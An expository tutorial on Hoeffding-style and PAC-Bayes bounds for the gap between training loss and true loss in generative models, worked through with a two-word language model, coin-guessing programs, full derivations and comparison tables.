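# Hoeffding-style and PAC-Bayes bounds on the gap between training loss and true loss in generative models

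## What is the gap between a generative model's training loss and its true loss?

A generative model, today almost always a neural network, learns a probability distribution from examples and can then produce new examples of the same kind, such as sentences, images or sound. Its developers train it by adjusting its parameters to reduce a number called the loss on a finite collection of data. This training loss is easy to compute, but the true loss, which is the model's average loss on new data, is impossible to compute in practice because nobody has the full distribution that the data came from. Generalization bounds are theorems that limit the difference between the two losses. Hoeffding-style bounds, which rest on a lemma by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, apply to a model fixed before anyone looks at the data. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend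 the result to models chosen by training on the data, as every generative model in use is.

### A model with two words

Suppose a language model only has to predict the word after "the cat", which is always either "sat" or "ran". In the language as a whole, "sat" follows 70% of the time and "ran" 30%, but the developer does not know this. The developer has ten training sentences, eight with "sat" and two with "ran", and so builds a model that gives "sat" a probability of 80% and "ran" 20%.

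The usual loss for such a model is the log-loss, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came. A "sat" costs this model 0.223 and a "ran" costs it 1.609, in units called nats. Write $h$ for the model and $\ell(h,x)$ for its loss on one data point $x$. The *empirical loss* is the average over the $n$ data points at hand, and the *population loss* is the expected loss on a fresh draw from the data distribution:

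$$\hat L(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h,x_i),\qquad L(h)=\mathbb{E}_x[\ell(h,x)].$$

Here $\hat L(h)$ is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500, and $L(h)$ is 0.7 × 0.223 + 0.3 × 1.609 = 0.639. The *generalization gap* is population loss minus empirical loss, $L(h) - \hat L(h)$, which is 0.139 in this example. A positive gap means that the model does worse on new data than on its training data. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) calls the same difference the generalization error, and many authors write "risk" for population loss.

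### The loss in four kinds of model

A language model uses the chain rule to compute the probability of a sequence as the probability of its first item, times that of the second given the first, and so on, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum (Chen, 2026, *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*). The log-loss of a sentence is therefore the sum of its next-word losses. If a model gives the words of "the cat sat" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 in turn, the sentence has probability 0.1 and a loss of 0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223 = 2.303 nats. During training, the model conditions on the real preceding words, never on words it generated.

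A variational autoencoder has an encoder network, which maps a data point to a distribution over short numerical codes, and a decoder network, which reconstructs the data point from a code. The loss is the reconstruction error plus a KL term (defined below), which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a simple fixed one, usually a standard normal. To generate a new data point, the model draws a code from the fixed distribution and decodes it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss is never smaller than the log-loss of the data point, so minimizing it lowers an upper bound on the log-loss.

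A generative adversarial network usually doesn't assign probabilities to data, so its log loss can't be computed. A generator turns random noise into a sample, and a second network, the critic, scores real and generated samples. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) defines the loss as the critic's mean score on real data minus its mean score on generated data. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change this loss. Training adjusts the critic to make the difference as large as possible, under a limit on how steeply its scores may change between nearby points. Fitting both the critic and the generator to the same data complicates the theory.

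To train a diffusion model, one adds random noise to a data point and has a network predict, from the noisy result, the noise that went in. The loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over noise levels and over draws of the noise. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The loss in common use drops the weights that the likelihood derivation attaches to the different noise levels; Lai and colleagues note that the best possible predictor stays the same. (On a finite training set, the predictor with the lowest empirical loss is one that reproduces the training examples, which makes diffusion models a peculiar case for these bounds.)

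### Why the training loss runs low

The counted model has a lower loss on the ten sentences (0.500) than the true 70/30 distribution (0.526), because counting finds the probabilities with the lowest possible loss on those sentences.

The general argument takes three steps. Let $\hat h$ be the model that training returns, which for simplicity has the lowest empirical loss of all the candidates, and let $h^*$ be the candidate with the lowest population loss. On every sample $\hat L(\hat h)\le \hat L(h^*)$, because training minimized $\hat L$. The choice of $h^*$ does not depend on the sample, so the average of $\hat L(h^*)$ over many samples is exactly $L(h^*)$. And $L(h^*)\le L(\hat h)$ by the definition of $h^*$. Putting these together,

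$$\mathbb{E}[\hat L(\hat h)]\;\le\; L(h^*)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[L(\hat h)].$$

On average, then, the gap of a trained model cannot be negative, but it can be negative in a single sample. If the ten sentences had split six to four, the counted model would have had an empirical loss of 0.673 and a population loss of 0.632, a gap of −0.041.

*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) traces the bias in the training loss to the dependence between the fitted model and the data used to estimate its loss. The training loss is an unbiased estimate of the population loss only for a model fixed in advance, so Simeone and Romano's description of it as unbiased is wrong for the trained model.

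Selecting the best-scoring of many models can produce a large gap even if none of them has learned anything. Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, consider programs that guess the outcome of 20 flips of a fair coin. The chance that a given program gets at least 90% right is 0.00020, but the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent programs does is 0.18. If each wrong guess counts as a loss of 1, such a program has an empirical loss of at most 0.10. Its expected loss on new flips is still 0.50, so the gap is at least 0.40.

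A thousand independent guessers is close to the worst case, because real candidate models resemble one another. Møllersen and Holsbø cite work in which this similarity slows overfitting to shared test sets. Counting the candidates therefore overstates the gap, and a good bound needs a subtler measure of how much selection took place, which PAC-Bayes bounds provide.

Testing on data that played no part in training works well for estimating the true loss of one finished model. The estimate becomes less reliable when the test data are reused. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) points out that the test error is an unbiased estimate only until someone picks the model with the lowest test error, since that model may have scored well partly by chance. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (Frey, Zhu and Gastpar, 2026) adds that setting test data aside leaves less for training, and that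 every adjustment based on test results strictly requires a new test set. A bound computed from the training data avoids both problems, if it is tight enough to be useful.

### KL divergence, and what a small gap leaves open

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution $q$ departs from another, $p$. For distributions over a list of outcomes it is

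$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

With $p$ the true 70/30 split and $q$ the counted 80/20 split, the KL divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ −0.093 + 0.122 ≈ 0.028 nats. It is zero only when the distributions agree, and it depends on their order, since swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.026. If all ten sentences had said "sat", which happens in about 3% of samples, the counted model would have given "ran" a probability of zero, and both the divergence and the population loss would have been infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds use the same formula to compare two distributions over models instead of over data.

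For the log-loss there is an exact link between KL divergence and population loss, which Lai and colleagues derive in two lines. Writing $H$ for the entropy of the data, meaning the log-loss that the true distribution itself would have,

$$L(h)=H+\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model}).$$

In the example, $H$ is 0.611, and 0.611 + 0.028 = 0.639, as before. A comparison of three models on the same ten sentences shows that the gap is a separate quantity.

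| Model ("sat"/"ran") | Empirical loss | Population loss | Gap | KL from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted, 80/20 | 0.500 | 0.639 | 0.139 | 0.028 |
| True, 70/30 | 0.526 | 0.611 | 0.085 | 0 |
| Even, 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.082 |

The even split has no gap on any sample, because its loss is ln 2 whatever the next word is, yet it is the model furthest from the truth. The true distribution, which has the lowest possible true loss, has a gap of 0.085 because the sample happens to be unrepresentative. So a bound on the gap does not show that the generated distribution is close to the real one. Adding the empirical loss to the bound gives an upper bound on $L(h)$, but turning that into an upper bound on the KL divergence requires subtracting the entropy $H$, which nobody knows exactly for English text or photographs.

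For the other kinds of model, the two statements are further apart. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it, an adversarial loss compares distributions only through a chosen class of tests, so a defect that no critic in the class can detect does not raise the generator's loss. For diffusion models, according to *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025), controlling the quality of the generated distribution requires bounding both the gap in the denoising loss and a term that measures how much the noising process differs when it starts from the sample instead of the true distribution. *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (2025) defines its gap differently from the one above, as the error of generated data minus the empirical error of reconstructions.

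How close a model is to the real data depends on how distance is measured. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the real data are spread evenly along a vertical line segment, and the model's output is spread evenly along a parallel segment a distance θ away. The Wasserstein-1 (or earth mover) distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it equals θ, so it shrinks to zero as the segments approach each other. The KL divergence is infinite unless θ is zero, however close the segments are.

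### Reading "with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample"

Nearly every bound on the gap holds "with probability at least 1 − δ". This probability is over the draw of the training data. It doesn't measure how sure the model is of its next word or how likely a given output is to be good. Imagine many developers who each collect their own ten sentences and build a model from counts. In this toy case we can calculate every possible gap. The statement "the gap is at most 0.14" is true for about 84% of the developers, so it holds with δ = 0.16. Getting δ below 0.05 requires the weaker statement "the gap is at most 0.44", which is true for 97% of them. For a particular developer the statement is either true or false, and the developer cannot tell which. The method guarantees only that the statement is false for at most a fraction δ of the people who use it.

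The toy calculation relied on knowing the 70/30 split. A useful bound has to hold for whatever distribution the data came from, which is partly why it is loose. Asking for more confidence loosens it only a little. In the standard PAC-Bayes form that Frey and colleagues give, δ enters only as ln(1/δ), divided by $n$. Lowering δ from one in twenty to one in a million raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 13.8, which hardly matters once there are a few thousand examples.

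The phrase also depends on the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed. Identically distributed means that every example comes from the same source, which is also the source of the new data on which the population loss is defined. Independent means that knowing one example gives no information about the others. If the eight "sat" sentences were copies of a single sentence from one children's book, the developer would have about three examples, not ten, and a bound computed with $n$ = 10 would be wrong. The words in running text are not independent, since each word depends on the words before it. The usual solution is to treat each document as one data point, so an article of ten thousand words counts once. Text can also fail to be identically distributed. *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* notes that the words appearing in text change over time and from situation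 to situation. A bound proved for last year's distribution therefore does not cover this year's.

### Sample size and loss range

The bounds that follow depend mainly on the sample size $n$ and the loss range $B$, which is the largest possible loss minus the smallest. Replacing one of the $n$ examples changes the empirical loss of a fixed model by at most $B/n$. In the PAC-Bayes bound that Simeone and Romano present, the range appears as $B^2/n$, so a loss with twice the range needs four times as much data for the same guarantee.

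$B$ is 1 for the coin-guessers. For the counted next-word model it is unbounded, because a word with probability zero has infinite loss. The developer can fix this by keeping each word's probability at or above 1%. The loss then lies between 0.01 and 4.61, so $B$ is about 4.6. On the unlucky sample of ten "sat"s, the fixed model has an empirical loss of 0.01 and a population loss of 1.39. This gap is large but finite, and Hoeffding's lemma now applies because it requires only that the loss have a finite range.

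## How does a limited loss range give a bound for one fixed model?

Suppose a developer fixes a model $h$ and only then draws $n$ independent data points. Suppose also that the loss of $h$ on any data point lies in an interval of length $B$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw,

$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality. It makes no assumptions about the shape of the data distribution or the model's internals, so it applies equally to the two-word model and a network with a trillion parameters. The proof is short, and PAC-Bayes bounds reuse most of it.

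### The Chernoff method

The gap is random because it depends on which data points are drawn, and the aim is to show that large positive values are rare. Markov's inequality states that if a quantity $Y$ is never negative, the probability that $Y$ is at least $t$ is at most $\mathbb{E}[Y]/t$ for any $t > 0$. For example, if $Y$ were at least 10 on more than a tenth of draws, its average would exceed 1.

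The gap can be negative, so Markov's inequality does not apply to it directly. The Chernoff method applies it to $\exp(\lambda\times\text{gap})$ instead, for some positive number $\lambda$. The exponential is always positive and rises with the gap, so the gap reaches $\varepsilon$ exactly when the exponential reaches $e^{\lambda\varepsilon}$. Markov's inequality then gives

$$P(\text{gap}\ge\varepsilon)\;\le\;e^{-\lambda\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}}\big].$$

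The expectation on the right is the exponential moment. The inequality holds for every positive $\lambda$, so we can choose $\lambda$ at the end.

Squaring the gap also makes it non-negative and leads to Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance. Exponentiating the gap gives a much tighter bound when δ is small. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 10,000 data points, Chebyshev's inequality limits the gap to 0.022 at δ = 0.05, and Hoeffding's limits it to 0.012. At δ = 0.000001, Hoeffding's limit is 0.026, while Chebyshev's is 5, which is useless because the gap can't exceed 1.

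### Hoeffding's lemma

The exponential moment depends on the data distribution, which the developer doesn't know. Hoeffding's lemma replaces it with a number that depends only on the range. If a random variable $X$ takes values in an interval of length $B$, then for every real $\lambda$

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda(X-\mathbb{E}X)}\big]\;\le\;e^{\lambda^2B^2/8}.$$

The proof below follows Bagchi (2020), *Efficient approximation of kernel functions*. Let $Z=X-\mathbb{E}X$, which has mean zero, and let $\psi(\lambda)=\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Z}]$. We need to show that $\psi(\lambda)\le\lambda^2B^2/8$.

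At $\lambda=0$ the function is $\ln 1=0$. Its first derivative is $\mathbb{E}[Ze^{\lambda Z}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Z}]$, which at $\lambda=0$ is just the mean of $Z$, also zero. So $\psi$ starts out flat at zero, and everything depends on how fast it can curve upwards. The second derivative is

$$\psi''(\lambda)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z^2e^{\lambda Z}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Z}]}-\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[Ze^{\lambda Z}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda Z}]}\right)^2.$$

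This is the mean of a square minus the square of a mean, which is the variance of a reweighted copy of $Z$. The copy takes each value $z$ with its original probability multiplied by $e^{\lambda z}$ and divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Reweighting moves probability towards larger values but adds no new ones, so the copy stays inside the same interval of length $B$.

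In the two-word example, let $X$ be minus the loss of the 80/20 model, so that a low loss on a data point increases the gap. Then $Z$ is 0.416 when the next word is "sat" (probability 0.7) and −0.970 when it is "ran" (probability 0.3). Reweighting with $\lambda=1$ changes the probabilities to about 0.90 and 0.10. The two values are still 1.386 apart, but the variance falls from 0.404 to 0.168.

By Popoviciu's inequality, a variable confined to an interval of length $B$ has variance at most $B^2/4$. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is no larger than the average squared distance from any point, including the midpoint of the interval. Every value lies within $B/2$ of the midpoint, so the variance is at most $(B/2)^2$. In the example, this limit on the variance is 0.480.

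Hence $\psi''\le B^2/4$ everywhere. Taylor's theorem says that for some $\theta$ between 0 and $\lambda$

$$\psi(\lambda)=\psi(0)+\lambda\psi'(0)+\tfrac{\lambda^2}{2}\psi''(\theta)\;\le\;0+0+\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\cdot\frac{B^2}{4}=\frac{\lambda^2B^2}{8},$$

which is the lemma. (Bagchi's printed expansion leaves out the factors $\lambda$ and $\lambda^2/2$, but the result is right.)

A normal variable with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ has exponential moment $e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2}$. A variable is *sub-Gaussian* if, after subtracting its mean, its exponential moment is at most this large for every $\lambda$ and some fixed $\sigma^2$. By Hoeffding's lemma, every variable with range $B$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma^2=B^2/4$. The rest of the derivation requires only that the loss is sub-Gaussian, so it also works for some losses with no upper limit.

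*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) includes proofs of the lemma and the inequality in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) describes how Lean's standard mathematics library defines sub-Gaussian variables and states Hoeffding's inequality for them.

### From one data point to n

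The gap is an average of $n$ terms, one for each data point:

$$L(h)-\hat L(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(L(h)-\ell(h,x_i)\big).$$

Because the developer fixed $h$ in advance, each term has mean zero and a range of at most $B$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and for independent data points the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations. Applying the lemma to each factor, with $\lambda/n$ in place of $\lambda$, gives

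$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}}\big]=\prod_{i=1}^n\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\frac{\lambda}{n}(L(h)-\ell(h,x_i))}\Big]\;\le\;\Big(e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n^2)}\Big)^n=e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n)}.$$

This is where extra data helps. Each factor contributes $1/n^2$ to the exponent and there are $n$ factors, which leaves $1/n$.

Putting this into the Chernoff inequality bounds the probability of a gap of at least $\varepsilon$ by $\exp(\lambda^2B^2/(8n)-\lambda\varepsilon)$. Setting that equal to δ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

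$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda B^2}{8n}+\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

As $\lambda$ increases, the range term grows and the confidence term shrinks. For $B=1$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, choosing $\lambda=100$ gives a limit of 0.031 and $\lambda=2{,}000$ gives 0.026. The best choice is $\lambda=\sqrt{8n\ln(1/\delta)}/B$, here about 490, which makes the two terms equal and gives 0.012. Substituting it into the formula produces the inequality at the head of the section. This $\lambda$ depends only on $n$, $B$ and $\delta$, so the developer can compute it before any data arrive. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) gives the same derivation with $\lambda$ written as $nt$.

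The inequality assumes independence but not identical distribution. Bagchi states it for independent variables that each have their own distribution and range, with $\sum_i(b_i-a_i)^2$ in place of $nB^2$. Identical distribution only ensures that the average expected loss equals the population loss on new data.

Hoeffding published the result in 1963, in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*. His contribution was a bound that needs only the range, but the method of using exponential moments was older. Chernoff (1952), in *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, used the minimum of the exponential moment to approximate tail probabilities, and Cramér (1938), in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory*, had already used the exponential reweighting that appears in the proof of the lemma. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information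 Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) traces the technique back further, to a 1927 textbook by S. N. Bernstein. According to *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020), Hoeffding also saw that the proof extends to certain dependent sequences, and Kazuoki Azuma later worked that version out.

### How much data a given gap takes

Solving the inequality for $n$ gives the number of data points that guarantees a gap of at most $\varepsilon$:

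$$n=\frac{B^2\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

| Loss range B | Largest gap allowed, ε | δ | Data points needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 60,000 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1,500,000 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 69,000 |

Halving the gap takes four times the data, and ten times the range takes a hundred times the data, while extra confidence stays cheap.

With 10,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap is 0.012 for $B=1$ and 0.12 for $B=10$. The next-word model that keeps every probability at or above 1% has a loss range of 4.6 nats, so its bound is 0.056 nats. If the data points are whole documents, averaging the loss per word keeps the range at 4.6 nats, whereas the range of the total loss grows with the number of words.

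For very small samples, the inequality can be true but useless. If a developer fixes the 80/20 model and then collects ten sentences, the inequality limits the gap to 0.54. But under the true 70/30 split, that model's gap can't exceed 0.42, even if all ten sentences contain "sat".

### When the range is a poor guide

*Notes on Randomized Algorithms* identifies the worst case for the lemma. Among variables with mean zero that lie between $-c$ and $c$, the largest exponential moment belongs to a fair choice between $-c$ and $c$, and it equals the hyperbolic cosine of $\lambda c$. With $x=\lambda c$,

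$$\ln\cosh x=\frac{x^2}{2}-\frac{x^4}{12}+\cdots,$$

while the lemma, with $B=2c$, gives $x^2/2$. The two agree to leading order. In the calculation with 10,000 data points the relevant $x$ is only about 0.024, where the difference is about one part in ten thousand.

The lemma is nearly tight for a fair coin, but the final bound is still loose because Markov's inequality is loose. Consider a program that guesses 10,000 fair coin flips and has a loss of 1 for each wrong guess. The bound limits its gap to 0.0122 with 95% confidence. By the normal approximation, the gap exceeds 0.0122 in only about 0.7% of samples, and a limit of 0.0082 would be enough for 95% confidence. According to Bentkus (2004), *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, nobody improved the 1963 inequalities until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them.

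The bound is much looser when the variance is small. Suppose a model picks the wrong next word 1% of the time, with a loss of 1 for each error and 0 for each correct answer. The loss range is 1, so the lemma allows for a variance of 0.25, but the real variance is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller. If the model makes 100 errors on 10,000 data points, three valid methods give very different upper limits on its true error rate.

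| Method | Upper limit on the true error rate (δ = 0.05) |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality, usual form | 2.22% |
| Hoeffding's inequality, KL form | 1.26% |
| Exact binomial calculation | 1.18% |

The KL form also comes from Hoeffding's 1963 work and holds for any loss between 0 and 1. If the population loss is $L$, the probability of an empirical loss of $t$ or less, for $t$ below $L$, is at most $e^{-n\,\mathrm{kl}(t\|L)}$. Here $\mathrm{kl}(t\|L)$ is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities $t$ and $L$. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) notes that this divergence is always at least $2(t-L)^2$, and substituting that smaller quantity gives the usual form. The substitution loosens the bound slightly when the loss is near one half and greatly when it is near zero.

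When every loss is 0 or 1, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, so the developer can calculate the bound exactly. It is the largest error rate at which 100 or fewer errors would still happen 5% of the time. John Langford set out this calculation in a 2005 tutorial, and *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* recommends always using it when losses are 0 or 1. Generative models' usual training losses, such as log-losses and denoising errors, take many values, so the exact calculation doesn't apply to them. The KL form works for those losses after they are rescaled to between 0 and 1, and other bounds use the measured variance.

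### The bound for a held-out test set

The requirement that the developer fix the model before the data come in sounds crippling for machine learning, but a test set satisfies it. Train on one set of data and set aside $m$ other points, drawn independently. Once training ends, the model is fixed, and the test points are still a fresh random sample. The inequality therefore applies with the test points as the data:

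$$L(\hat h)\;\le\;\hat L_{\text{test}}(\hat h)+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

The bound holds regardless of how long training ran, how many parameters the model has or whether it memorized its training data. With 10,000 test points, a loss between 0 and 1 and a test loss of 0.300, the developer can certify a population loss of at most 0.312 with 95% confidence. Bounding the gap in both directions at once requires $\ln(2/\delta)$ instead of $\ln(1/\delta)$, which widens the margin from 0.0122 to 0.0136.

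*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a thesis on why large networks do well on new data, calls a bound of this kind as tight as any bound could be, since collecting more test data makes it as small as one likes. But the thesis objects that the bound explains nothing, since it accounts for a model's success on unseen data only by its success on other unseen data. It argues that a real explanation should use no more information than the training algorithm had, which means working from the training set. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) adds, following Langford, that a test bound can be used to evaluate a model but not to learn one.

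### Which step fails for a trained model

This proof fails when a trained model $\hat h$ is evaluated on its own training points. Markov's inequality and the choice of $\lambda$ are still valid, but the step that multiplies $n$ expectations together is not. Because $\hat h$ depends on all $n$ data points, its loss on the first one, $\ell(\hat h,x_1)$, also depends on the other $n-1$. The terms $L(\hat h)-\ell(\hat h,x_i)$ are therefore no longer independent, and the expectation of their product need not equal the product of their expectations. Their means may not be zero either, because training lowers the loss on exactly these points. Hoeffding's lemma only bounds how far a variable strays from its own mean, so it does not directly bound terms whose mean is not zero.

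Treating $\hat h$ as fixed after training does not make Hoeffding's inequality apply to its training loss. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* points out that fixing the trained model means fixing the sample that produced it. The training points are then constants, so their average loss is also constant and the inequality has no random deviation to bound. With a test set, the inequality does apply, because the test points are still random after the training data is fixed.

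The formula can fail badly when the model is chosen using the training data. Suppose that images come from a distribution so varied that no image ever appears twice. For every possible list of 10,000 images, imagine a model with a loss of 0 on the images in its list and 1 on all others. Any one of these models, chosen before the sample is drawn, satisfies Hoeffding's inequality because the sample contains none of its listed images, so the empirical and population losses are both 1 and the gap is zero. But if training returns the model whose list is the training set, its empirical loss is 0 and its population loss is 1. The gap is then 1 on every sample, whereas the formula would give a gap of at most 0.012 on 95% of samples.

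By Hoeffding's inequality, the samples that give any one fixed model a misleadingly low empirical loss have total probability at most δ. These samples can differ from one model to the next, so training can pick, for every possible sample, a model for which that sample is misleading. The thousand coin-guessers were a milder version of this problem, since a misleading score was very unlikely for each program but not for the whole group. A bound for trained models has to hold for all candidate models at once, with high probability over the draw of the data.

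## How is the bound extended to a model chosen after seeing the data?

For a bound to hold for a model chosen after seeing the data, the probability that the sample is misleading for at least one candidate model must stay below δ. If the developer can list the candidates, it is enough to keep the sum of their individual probabilities below δ. Neural networks with continuously varying weights can't be listed this way, so they require the PAC-Bayes argument, which averages over models instead.

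### A list of models

Suppose the developer lists the candidate models, finitely or infinitely many, before seeing any data, and gives each model $h$ a number $\pi(h)\ge 0$ so that the numbers sum to at most 1. These numbers form the *prior*, which need not express anyone's beliefs (van Erven, 2014, *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial*).

Now apply Hoeffding's inequality to each model with a failure probability of $\delta\,\pi(h)$ instead of δ. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). The chance that the inequality fails for any model on the list is therefore at most $\sum_h\delta\,\pi(h)\le\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every model on the list at once,

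$$L(h)-\hat L(h)\;\le\;B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Because this bound holds for every model at once, it holds for the one that training returns. It differs from the bound for a fixed model only by the extra term $\ln(1/\pi(h))$.

The thousand programs that guess 20 coin flips each have a prior of 1/1,000. At δ = 0.05, the fixed-model formula limits the gap to 0.27. The best of the thousand gets at least 16 flips right, and so exceeds this limit, 99.7% of the time. The extra term, ln 1,000 = 6.9, raises the limit to 0.498. Only a program with a perfect score exceeds that, and the chance that any of the thousand gets one is about 0.1%.

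A prior can also come from a way of describing models. Suppose the developer fixes a file format in which no model's file is the beginning of another's. If the file for model $h$ takes $C(h)$ bits, the numbers $2^{-C(h)}$ add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so they can serve as the prior. Then $\ln(1/\pi(h))=C(h)\ln 2$, or about $0.69\,C(h)$ nats. Researchers have used such priors to obtain guarantees for compressed language models.

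Ignoring δ, the bound falls below the loss range $B$ only when the model's description is shorter than about 2.9 bits per training example. A model that stores its training images in full needs far more than that, so it gets no useful guarantee. This is correct, because its gap is 1. Alquier gives the example of a network that sorts 100 × 100 pixel images into two classes. It has 1,000,100 weights, each either +1 or −1, so describing it takes one bit per weight, or about 693,000 nats in total. With 10,000 training images and no training errors, the bound on the error rate is 5.9. (Alquier prints 13.58.) Since no error rate can exceed 1, this bound is *vacuous*, meaning no better than what the developer knew without training.

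The union bound is very loose when many candidate models behave almost identically, because it adds their failure probabilities as though they failed on different samples. It also fails for real-valued weights, because most priors then give each individual model a probability of zero, which makes $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ infinite. Van Erven describes PAC-Bayes bounds as a continuous version of the union bound that fixes both problems.

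### A distribution over models

To cover a model chosen after seeing the data, a PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. Training returns this distribution, called the *posterior* ρ. A common choice is to take the trained weights and add normal noise to each. One then draws a new model from ρ each time one scores a sentence or generates an image. Let $L(\rho)$ and $\hat L(\rho)$ be the population and empirical losses averaged over draws from ρ. The prior π is also a distribution over the same models, but the developer has to fix it before seeing the data.

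The terms "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, where the posterior follows from the prior by Bayes' rule. PAC-Bayes bounds do not require this. *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2020) describes the prior as an analytical device that the training algorithm may or may not use, and leaves the posterior unrestricted.

### The derivation

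The proof starts from the exponential moment of one fixed model, which Hoeffding's lemma bounds:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}(h)}\big]\le e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n)}.$$

*Averaging over the prior.* The right-hand side is the same for every $h$, so the inequality still holds after averaging the left-hand side over models drawn from π. The order of the two averages can then be swapped:

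$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\,e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}(h)}\Big]\le e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n)}.$$

The swap is valid only if π does not depend on the data. Suppose a developer chose, after training, a prior concentrated on the model that memorized its 10,000 training images. That model's gap is 1 for every training sample drawn, so the left-hand side would be $e^{\lambda}$. With λ = 490, the best value for a fixed model at that sample size, the left-hand side would be $e^{490}$, far above the right-hand side of $e^{3}$.

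*Markov's inequality.* The quantity in square brackets is positive and depends only on the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it is therefore no more than $1/\delta$ times the bound on its average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\,e^{\lambda\,\text{gap}(h)}\le \frac{1}{\delta}\,e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n)}.$$

Whether a sample is good depends only on π and λ, not on the posterior. On a good sample, every later step therefore holds for all posteriors at once, including one the developer chooses after seeing the data.

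*Change of measure.* It remains to turn a statement about models drawn from π into one about models drawn from ρ. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality says that for any function $f$ of the model and any ρ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[f(h)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[e^{f(h)}\big].$$

For a list of models the proof takes one line. Multiplying and dividing by $\rho(h)$, and dropping any models with $\rho(h)=0$, gives

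$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi}\big[e^{f(h)}\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\Big[e^{f(h)-\ln\frac{\rho(h)}{\pi(h)}}\Big]\;\ge\;e^{\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}[f(h)]-\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)}.$$

The last step is Jensen's inequality: the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. Taking logarithms finishes the proof.

Setting $f(h)=\lambda\,\text{gap}(h)$, inserting the Markov step and dividing by λ gives the PAC-Bayes bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for all posteriors ρ at once,

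$$L(\rho)-\hat L(\rho)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda B^2}{8n}.$$

### What the terms mean

The range term $\lambda B^2/(8n)$ and the confidence term $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ also appear in the bound for a fixed model. The new term, $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)/\lambda$, is zero if the developer ignores the data and keeps ρ = π, and it grows as training moves ρ away from π.

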